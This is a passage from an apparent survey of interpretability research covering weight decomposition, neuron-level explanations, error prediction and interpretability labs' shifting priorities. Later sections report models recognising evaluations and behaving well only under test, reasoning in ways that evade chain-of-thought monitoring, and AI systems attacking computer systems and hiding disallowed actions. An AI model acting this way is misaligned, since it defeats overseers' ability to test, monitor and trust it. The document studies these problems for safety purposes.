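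At each training step, the method estimates from gradients how much each component influences the output on the current inputs. It keeps the k most influential, runs the network on their sum alone, and adjusts them so that the output matches the original. Two further penalties make all the components add up to the original weights and keep each component's rank low.

### Toy models with known mechanisms

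The three overlapping directions in a plane, from the discussion of superposition, show what the method should find. Let W be a matrix with those directions as its three columns, and let a small network compute

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

so that it squeezes three inputs into two dimensions and then tries to restore them. If only the second input is on, Wx depends only on the second column. The natural components are therefore three matrices, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Standard techniques such as singular value decomposition can't find them, because they split a matrix with two rows into at most two parts.

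Braun and colleagues tested networks of this kind with five inputs in two dimensions and with 40 inputs in ten. The recovered components pointed in almost the same directions as the true columns, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996 (1 is perfect), but were only about 89 and 94 per cent as long as those columns.

In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons had to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 inputs, so each neuron took part in several computations. The method found a component for each of the 100 functions. Removing half of the components usually changed the output little, as long as the components for the active inputs remained. Some components also carried part of a second function, more often when the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

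The method was impractical for larger networks. Each component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on settings such as k, whose correct values nobody would know in advance for a real model.

### Random masks instead of a fixed number

In June 2025 Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with both problems. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, or subcomponents:

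W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Given an activation x, subcomponent c outputs U_c(V_c·x). The dot product measures how far x extends along the read direction V_c, and the result scales the write direction U_c. Each subcomponent can be stored as just two vectors. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which superposition requires.

To replace k, they trained small networks to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1, on each input. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a mask m, drawn at random between g and 1. A subcomponent with a g of 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with a g of 0 can be anywhere from fully off to fully on, and the output shouldn't change. A penalty on g pushes the predictions towards 0, so that only the subcomponents that the network needs keep a high g.

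The new method recovered the columns in the toy models with almost perfect directions and lengths, and it worked on a three-layer network where the earlier method had failed. The two methods differed on the output matrix of the 50-neuron network. The earlier method had split it into about 100 components, one per function, whereas the new one treated it as a single block that every input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the earlier split was wrong and attribute it to a bad choice of k. They had not been sure beforehand which result to expect, so the mechanisms of a toy model aren't always as well known as the term suggests.

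Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the method to attention. They trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find an earlier marker in a sequence and repeat the token after it. In the expected circuit, the token after the marker first attends to the marker, and the end of the sequence then attends to that token. Five of the six decomposed matrices used one subcomponent each. The sixth, which carries the identity of one of 128 possible tokens, used 11. The decomposed model's output closely matched the original's, but the attention pattern in one layer did not.

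They also decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Only 96 subcomponents were active. In the first feed-forward block, two were specific to Bryant's name and one to "Woods". Removing one athlete's directions from the original weights made the model much less likely to predict that athlete's sport and had little effect on its prediction for the other athlete. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

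These subcomponents look promising for editing, but two sentences are very little evidence about a mechanism. The subcomponent for "Woods" might also carry much else that GPT-2 associates with the name. Christensen and Smith also warn that when a model needs only a small part of itself to process the data, a decomposition can build a new circuit out of the unused part. They added a loss to discourage this.

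### Why removing all the unused parts together is too weak a test

An obvious way to check a decomposition is to remove everything it marks as unused and see whether the output stays the same. But suppose that a network's output on some input is

3 + 5m_A − 5m_B

where m_A and m_B are the masks of two components, A and B. With both on, the output is 3. With both off, it is still 3, so the test counts them both as unused. Yet removing A alone gives −2, and removing B alone gives 8. The two components cancel each other, and the network depends on both being there. An engineer who deleted A because it was "unused" would break the network.

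In their 2026 work on language models, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that any combination of the unused components be removable, in full or in part. Under this rule, both A and B count as important.

The weaker test would accept a lookup table. For each text in the training data, someone could invent a component that gives the right output on that text when all the others are off, then add one more component to make the total equal the original weights. These components would have nothing to do with how the network works. The stricter test excludes them, because leaving some of the other texts' components on would ruin the output. The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains it on a second text, the two sets together should work on both.

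Random masks test many combinations of components, but they can miss the worst ones. Suppose 50 components each add 0.1 to the output and 50 others each subtract 0.1. With random masks, the typical error is only about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel. Turning off only the 50 negative components gives an error of 5. Bushnaq and colleagues look for such cases with adversarial ablation, which uses gradient ascent to find masks, within the permitted range from g to 1, that change the output as much as possible. When they left this step out of training, they found decompositions for which a search could find masks that made the model perform worse than random guessing.

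### The training loss

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, keeps the rank-one subcomponents and the masks. A single transformer, which receives the activations from all the layers, now predicts the importance of every subcomponent at every position. The complete loss is

L = 0.5 L_adv + 0.5 L_rand + 0.0002 L_imp + 0.0001 L_freq + 10⁷ L_rem

- **L_adv** measures how far the output moves under the adversarial masks. The measure is KL divergence, a standard gap between two lists of probabilities that is 0 when they are identical.
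- **L_rand** is the same for random masks.
- **L_imp** is the sum of g^p over all subcomponents, averaged over positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a simple count of the subcomponents in use.
- **L_freq** charges extra for subcomponents that are in use often.
- **L_rem** penalises whatever part of the weights the subcomponents leave out. This remainder counts as one more component for each matrix, with its importance fixed at 0, so the total is always exact.

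The loss includes L_freq because a rank-one subcomponent can still contain two unrelated computations. If a subcomponent is fully important at s positions in a batch, L_freq adds a penalty proportional to s log₂(1 + s). This expression is about 385 for one subcomponent that is fully important at 64 positions, and about 323 in total for two that are fully important at 32 positions each. L_imp is the same in both cases, so only L_freq favors the split.

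The logarithm can also be justified by description length. A small error in a subcomponent's numbers does damage every time the network uses it, so a frequently used subcomponent needs more bits of precision. The number of extra bits grows roughly with the logarithm of how often it is used.

Description length also guides how to group subcomponents from different matrices into full components. Bushnaq and colleagues choose the grouping that minimises

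Σ_i s_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

where k is the number of groups, s_i is how often group i is in use, and r_i is its total rank. Naming one group out of k takes log₂ k bits, and α sets the cost of examining a larger group. Merging two subcomponents that always occur together saves naming both, whereas merging two that rarely do forces a person to examine machinery that wasn't needed. In the end the researchers seldom used the groups, because most subcomponents made sense individually.

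### A language model with 67 million weights

They applied the method to a four-layer transformer they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They decomposed all 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, but not the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 ended up with a non-negligible average importance. At a typical position, 205 of these 9,972, or about 2 per cent, had an importance above 0.

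The table shows how well the model predicted text under different masks. Lower loss is better. "Compute recovered" is the share of the original training run that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| On if importance is above 0, otherwise off | 2.94 | 11.8% |
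| On if importance is above 0.1, otherwise off | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| On if importance is above 0.5, otherwise off | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents removes 98 per cent of the live ones and raises the loss by 0.23, so the model gives the correct next token a probability about a fifth lower on (geometric) average. A model only 12 per cent of the way through its training has the same loss, because late training improves a model slowly. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier study in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features recovered 10 per cent of the training compute. The two figures are hard to compare, because the models may have used their training compute with different efficiency.

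The adversarial results are much worse. After 20 steps of searching for bad masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A divergence of 25 roughly means that the altered model gives the original's likely tokens a probability below one in a billion. The search could change only what the decomposition had marked as at least partly removable.

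Bushnaq and colleagues reply that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits each add a little noise that normally averages out, like the 100 small contributions above. A search that keeps all the positive noise and removes all the negative noise can break the output without revealing anything useful. They suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that someone might realistically perform, such as removing everything about biology.

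This is a fair point about the ideal standard, but it probably explains only part of the failure. The researchers made the search use the same settings for all 128 texts in a batch to stop it from exploiting noise in individual texts. The search still found settings that destroyed the model's predictions. The researchers suspect that much greater robustness is possible.

### Comparison with transcoders

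Bushnaq and colleagues trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four feed-forward blocks at once. With each method trained in its usual way, the weight decomposition increased loss less for a given number of active parts, however they counted the parts. It also avoided feature splitting. When they gave it eight times as much capacity, the number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of live transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary.

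The weight decomposition's advantage in accuracy came partly from its training objective. Transcoders usually learn to match each layer's activations, whereas the weight decomposition learns to match the model's final output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the best one raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the weight decomposition.

However, those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when tested on activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. Those trained on activations with such errors raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 when tested on the original activations. The increase from the weight decomposition stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 under all the conditions. Some of the transcoders had apparently learned to compensate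 for one another's errors instead of imitating each block. Other replacements for these blocks can therefore be more accurate, but the weight decomposition is more reliable when conditions change, which matters more for isolating mechanisms.

To compare how easy subcomponents and transcoder features were to interpret, the researchers had a language model pick out which of five texts did not activate a given subcomponent or feature. Subcomponents scored about as well as the features of normally trained transcoders, but only after the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

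### Attention to the previous token

Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token. In this model, that head is in the second layer and gives the previous token about 60 per cent of its attention. Several other heads in the layer do the same thing more weakly, so studying one head at a time would divide what may be a single behaviour.

Subcomponents can cross these boundaries. A head's attention from one position to an earlier one depends on the product of a query, computed at the later position, and a key, computed at the earlier one. Splitting the query and key matrices splits this product too. Apart from an adjustment for the distance between the positions, each head's attention score is

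Σ_{c,c′} (V_c·x)(U_c·U_c′)(V_c′·x′)

where c runs over query subcomponents, c′ over key subcomponents, x is the activation at the later position and x′ the one at the earlier position. Each term is the contribution of one pair.

One pair of query and key subcomponents had the largest weights in the layer. The query subcomponent was important at 96.7 per cent of positions and the key subcomponent at 99.8 per cent, and their product was greatest at short distances in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made almost no difference. This is good evidence that one computation produces the attention to recent tokens across several heads.

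It is weaker evidence that the query subcomponent is a separate mechanism, because the same subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, which helps the heads attend to the last boundary in the text. Deleting the query subcomponent would therefore disturb both behaviours. In this layer, the query-key pair seems to be the separable unit.

### Six parts or 150

The adversarial test also affects conclusions about circuits. For the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the fewest subcomponents that could produce this answer with all others off. Six were enough, and they have a simple interpretation: four carry the fact that a princess is female to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" by making pronouns like "her" more likely. With only these six on, the probability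 of "her" rose to 0.895.

The six subcomponents gave the answer a higher probability than the full model did, which is a reason for caution. When the researchers searched for harmful masks on the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six can produce the answer, but they can't suppress the parts of the network that favour other words. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by switching off everything else. When they required the circuit to withstand this kind of search, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and adversarial masks still lowered the probability to 0.443. They have not worked out what most of the 150 do.

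### Rewriting the emoticons

The best test of a mechanism in the weights is to rewrite it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that a colon in an emoticon would always lead to "o". They couldn't simply change what follows a colon, because colons have many other uses. In the third layer, they found six subcomponents that were active on the opening characters of emoticons and had little or no activity elsewhere. They edited one, keeping its read direction V and replacing its write direction U:

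W′ = W − (U + αû)Vᵀ

Here û is the direction that raises the score of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because V·x is negative on emoticons.

The edit worked, and the researchers measured its side effects separately on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and on all other text. For comparison, they trained low-rank adapters (small additions to the same matrix) to make the same change with as few side effects as possible. An adapter trained on ten examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but larger ones on other text. One trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects in both places.

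So conventional training beats the hand edit when there is enough data. The hand edit needed no training examples of its own, and a person can see exactly what it changed, but it depended on a decomposition that took a lot of compute. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they chose the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. Editing a subcomponent that many behaviours share, such as the query subcomponent for previous tokens, would be a much harder test.

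### Cost and the choice of loss

The decomposition took 400,000 training steps and used about a quarter as much text as the model's own training, but each step required running the model several times. The transformer that predicts causal importance has about 540 million weights, judging by its published dimensions, or eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

The network that chooses which subcomponents to switch on is large enough that it could supply part of the answer through its choices, much as the nonlinear alignment maps did the computation themselves. Adversarial masks limit this because the output has to hold up when those choices are changed, but the collapse after 160 steps shows that they limit it only loosely.

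In reply to concerns about computation, Braun and colleagues argue that explaining a whole network with sparse autoencoders might not take any less, because it would mean training one for every layer and then working out how their features connect. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for the kind of text someone cares about. That would save computation but bring back the danger that Christensen and Smith encountered with their two sentences.

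The results also depend on the loss. If the penalty on importance is too high, the decomposition reproduces the model badly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that any of their loss terms is the best choice. More fundamentally, they acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is not necessarily a short description of the computation, because a few simple matrices can interact in complicated ways through the network's nonlinear steps. Their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt, but not the rule that connects them. They found early signs that the interactions are simpler than they might have been, but call the evidence far from definitive.

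### Rank-one parts with two computations

A rank-one subcomponent can carry two unrelated signals if V·x is large and positive on one kind of text and large and negative on another, because later layers can respond to the positive and negative values differently. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some of their decompositions. One of the six parts in the princess circuit is active on both women's names and scientific text.

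In a more extreme theoretical case, layers 21 neurons wide carry 64 circuits, in groups of eight that share the same starting or target neurons. The eight circuits in a group add up to a single rank-one matrix, and since only one circuit is active at a time, L_imp does not favor separating them. The researchers address this problem directly with L_freq, but it only reduces the penalty for splitting, so an engineer who deleted the component for women's names might still damage the model's scientific writing.

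### Whether there is one true decomposition

These experiments assume that real networks have true mechanisms to find. One way to look for evidence of this is to repeat the decomposition from different random starting points. If a network has one correct set of parts, each run should produce the same parts.

Subcomponents from different runs agreed only partly. When the researchers matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole rank-one matrices, it was 0.28. Transcoders trained on the final output agreed slightly less (0.44 for ordinary transcoders and 0.35 for cross-layer ones), but those trained in the usual way agreed more (0.81 and 0.61).

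Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have a whole space of equally good decompositions, just as training can reach many equally good sets of weights. They consider faithfulness to the network's computation more important than agreement between runs. Consistency isn't enough by itself, since a method could make the same mistake every time. But if many decompositions are equally faithful, no single one identifies the network's mechanisms in the strict sense. They could still be useful for engineering if every decomposition led to edits with predictable effects. The comparison between runs measured only the directions of the parts, so it doesn't show whether this is the case.

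## Evidence from large models and practical use

Most of the studies so far tested their findings on the task they were designed to explain. A mechanism would be more useful if it also helped with a separate problem, such as deciding when to trust a model's answer.

### Predicting wrong answers

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers were right on five tasks. Earlier work had supplied good algorithms for picking the right name in a sentence and for saying whether a price lies between two limits. The researchers had only partial algorithms for the other three tasks, which were recalling facts from RAVEL, answering exam questions in the MMLU benchmark, and following instructions in a test called UnlearnHP.

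The researchers then changed the questions in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The model's accuracy fell, and they checked which methods could still distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

The simplest method uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the words of its own answer. Another trains a probe to recognise right answers from an activation. The new method, counterfactual simulation, uses a subspace that distributed alignment search (DAS) has already found for a variable of the algorithm. It copies the contents of this subspace from the run on the new question into runs on k questions that the model has answered correctly. Suppose the right name in a new sentence is the first of the two. Copying that position into a sentence that begins "Anna and Tom" should make the model answer "Anna".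 The prediction is the share of copies that work:

f = (1/k) Σ_i 1[answer after swap i = answer the algorithm predicts]

If the share is low, the model probably didn't reach its answer in the usual way, so the answer is suspect.

The table shows results for five of the ten changes. Each score is the chance that a method rates a right answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Probe on the last token | Probe on the causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
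|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.997 |
| New worked examples in RAVEL prompts | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Distracting text in exam questions | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP prompts reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

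Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. The probe on the last token scored higher on familiar price questions (0.96 against 0.91) but failed when the currency changed, so those questions alone were not enough to choose between the methods.

Part of the gain comes from where the probe is applied. Averaged over all ten changes, the same kind of probe scored 0.78 on the causal variables, 0.71 on the last token and 0.68 on the part of the activation outside the causal variables. This supports Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply to the theorem about unlimited alignment maps. A map that had only memorised its training examples probably wouldn't predict which questions about lira a model gets wrong.

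The method can miss errors, though. Its simplest version uses the model's own answer as the predicted answer. If the model stores a wrong value in the variable early on and then uses it normally, the swaps will agree with the wrong answer. Huang and colleagues also found some early-layer subspaces that had high interchange intervention accuracy but were poor at predicting errors on changed questions. They suspect that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it gets the final answer right.

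Counterfactual simulation also requires knowledge of the algorithm and k extra runs for each question. The researchers knew only that the MMLU questions were multiple choice, and on the unaltered ones the causal methods did no better than plain confidence. The experiment makes a good practical case for finding causal variables, but it doesn't require a variable to be separate from the others. A subspace that carried the right position and five unrelated pieces of information could predict errors just as well.

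### Whether neurons need untangling

DAS learns new directions because most researchers think individual neurons are too mixed to use. Goodfire, the company behind the weight decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues, challenged this assumption in late 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026). Its working hypothesis is that networks are already made of parts a person can understand, so nobody has to train a second model to untangle them.

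The essay begins with InceptionV1, an image classifier that many early interpretability researchers studied. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Researchers blamed superposition. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural changes that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

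If superposition were the cause, smaller networks should mix more unrelated things, because they have less room. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and didn't see this. Instead, the neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

Cammarata also withdraws a well-known piece of evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it.

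This is a strong case that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for one vision model. The evidence is less settled for language models, which have to represent far more. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

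Better models and tools may explain much of that difference, but the definition of "one job" matters too. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this spread to related inputs recursive generalisation and does not regard it as arbitrary mixing. Similarly, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how one treats such cases. A person who has already seen what activates a neuron can often find an explanation that connects the examples, so a better test is whether a description predicts which new inputs will activate it.

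### Testing the descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward blocks on each token. To check which activations matter, they first removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in these blocks on each run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3 per cent of its range.

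They then traced what drives each neuron when it is strongly active and how later parts of the network use its output. They grouped each neuron's traces into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

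- Another model read a description and had to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text. It was right 95 per cent of the time.
- A model used the description to guess the neuron's strong activations word by word. Putting these guesses in place of the real values repaired 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that this kind of repair could achieve.
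- The descriptions were good enough to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The repair test is the most convincing because it checks whether a description captures what the rest of the network uses from the neuron. Telling relevant passages from random text is a much easier test. The description "Colorado" would score well on it even if the neuron responded only to the state's ski resorts.

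The small rise in loss is also hard to interpret. In the much smaller model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of about 5 per cent meant the model performed only as well as a copy that had received about a quarter of the training. The relationship may be different in a larger model, but a 2.9 per cent rise could still mean a real loss of ability.

In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also points out that the results depend on the text the researchers used, and that people want interpretability mostly for surprising behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The post suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what a model will do than reading the prompt does. Tigges and colleagues'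 newly written passages are a start, but they pushed neurons in the direction the descriptions already predicted.

### Describing a neuron and changing a mechanism

Even a perfectly described neuron may not be a separate mechanism. Neurons are easy to change separately in the sense that each one adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's strength, to the activation, and an engineer can delete that vector without changing any other weights. But as with whole layers, this is only useful if the neuron corresponds to something the engineer wants to change.

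Suppose ten neurons each add 0.5 to the score of "Denver" after "The capital of Colorado is", and one of them is the neuron for Colorado. Deleting that neuron leaves nine-tenths of the support for "Denver" in place and may weaken many other predictions about Colorado. Even if the neuron's description is accurate, no part of the network is dedicated to the fact that Denver is the capital.

Real networks seem to have both of these problems. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also think neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, but they report that models spread facts over many neurons. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that do addition in Llama. These are an example of sharing, since changing them to fix questions about months would probably disturb ordinary sums too.

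Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks. Without any training, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the activations steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by fine-tuning.

Shone and Dunlap's results on "unlearning" show why changing a model's output isn't enough. Developers use unlearning methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Developers who checked only the model's answers would count this as a success, even though the mechanism that had supplied the dangerous answers was still there.

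Goodfire's evidence therefore bears mainly on which units to study. It fits the earlier benchmark result that features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave no overall advantage over plain neurons. But DAS usually beat both, so the most separable units may be new directions in activation space. Someone could test whether describable neurons are also separable by changing one neuron at a time and measuring the effect on every other concept, as Mueller and colleagues did with SAE features.

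### Two laboratories change course

While Goodfire became more optimistic about understanding whole networks, two of the largest interpretability teams made it less of a priority. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now picks practical problems whose solutions it thinks will help make artificial general intelligence safe, and measures its progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding a goal that someone has deliberately trained into a model.

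Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The measured rate was 0 per cent, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers at the company subtracted a vector for "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

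Getting this result did not require isolating a mechanism, but separating mechanisms still matters for interpreting it. If the vector also changed something else, such as the model's caution, some of the 8 per cent could be a side effect. Nanda and colleagues describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work.

Some of the team's reasons come from its experiments with SAEs, on which it spent much of 2024. It predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. They generally didn't, and SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, although they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for. Huang and colleagues did succeed on unfamiliar questions, probably because they chose their subspaces by causal role, whereas an SAE learns its features by reconstructing activations.

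The team also cites obstacles from earlier sections that make it hard to separate mechanisms, such as the persistent error of learned dictionaries and the tendency of other parts of a network to take over when a researcher removes one.

Nanda and colleagues recommend that other researchers work on practical tasks, where they judge that one more person would usually do more good than on complete reverse-engineering. They base this partly on these results and partly on the substantial weight they give to artificial general intelligence arriving within two to five years. Someone who expected it in forty years could accept all the experimental results and still fund complete reverse-engineering instead. Nanda and colleagues don't say that complete reverse-engineering is useless or should stop, and they can't rule out that it would work with more time.

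Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Its main goal had been to break models into interpretable components and explain how these work together. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that monitoring activations directly has become more urgent, because people can learn less about newer models by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

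The other main reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and Lindsey expects interpretability to help.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Other methods supported these findings.

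These descriptions are useful without dividing the network into mechanisms, since each one covers a whole activation. A forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the model writing the descriptions may invent thoughts. An investigator who wanted to repair the network would still have to find the part responsible.

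So neither change of priorities is evidence that networks lack separate mechanisms. Both teams changed priorities because they found that they could do useful work without a complete account, and because they think such work is urgent.

### The case for complete explanations

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, answered DeepMind's announcement within a week. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two reasons for trying to understand networks fully. The first is that different internal causes can produce the same behaviour. An honest model and a scheming one may give identical answers in every test, so a researcher who sees only the answers can't tell them apart. Gao compares relying on the answers alone to fixing software by printing a few values at a time, when a debugger would show at once which assumptions were wrong.

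The second reason is that future AI will probably differ a lot from today's. People who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. Huang and colleagues' results give this argument some small-scale support, since knowing the algorithm helped them predict failures on unfamiliar questions.

Gao also argues that ambitious research can measure its progress. One could replace a model's activations with values guessed from written explanations and see how much performance the model loses. Tigges and colleagues have since done something like this for single neurons. Doing it for every neuron at once would be far harder, because each guess would add error. Gao says that all existing methods score exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

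Gao cites work on models trained with very few connections as a sign of progress. Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing a name had 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and left out the feed-forward blocks. In the sparse models, about six channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar difficulty. These circuits also pass a somewhat stricter test, in which they must still work when everything else in the model is set to its average value over the whole training text.

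The comparison is not quite fair because the researchers trained new models to be simple rather than explaining an existing one. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the methods could extend to existing models. Even in the sparse models, randomly chosen neurons are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because a model contains much of the detail of the world, more than any person can hold in mind. Answering even one question about the model with certainty would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The backup heads in GPT-2 small illustrate this problem. The commenter also asks how settling for explanations that are merely better than the alternatives would differ from pragmatic work.

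Another commenter replies that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less. If developers use a monitor's signal to train a model, they may teach the model to hide whatever the monitor looks for, whereas someone who understood the cause could correct it directly. The danger seems real, but correcting the cause requires an explanation complete enough to find it, and the first commenter doubts that we can get one.

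A commenter on DeepMind's announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected that asking for results within ten years discourages important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Others answered that most progress comes from small steps. Neither side offered a measurement that could settle the disagreement, and both kinds of research can continue at the same time.

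### Explanations for debugging

A possible compromise is to judge explanations by whether they let an engineer debug a model. The engineer would find the mechanism behind a fault, change it, and show that nothing else had changed on a stated set of inputs. This is close to the original goal of changing one mechanism at a time, but it does not require one true decomposition, so any explanation that led to a correct repair would be acceptable.

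The first step is stricter than finding a circuit, because the engineer would also search for inputs where the fault occurs without the mechanism, or where the mechanism is active without causing the fault. Either would show that the explanation was incomplete. The six subcomponents for "The princess lost" would fail this test, since they produced the right pronoun only while the rest of the network was suppressed.

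Bushnaq and colleagues' edit to the emoticons comes closer, but they measured its side effects on samples of text, which can miss rare side effects. One could test an edited version of the XOR network on all four inputs. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token prompts, so a guarantee would have to come from a proof that covers many inputs at once. Standard attention layers make such proofs difficult, which is a reason to try them first on small parts of a model and narrow sets of inputs.
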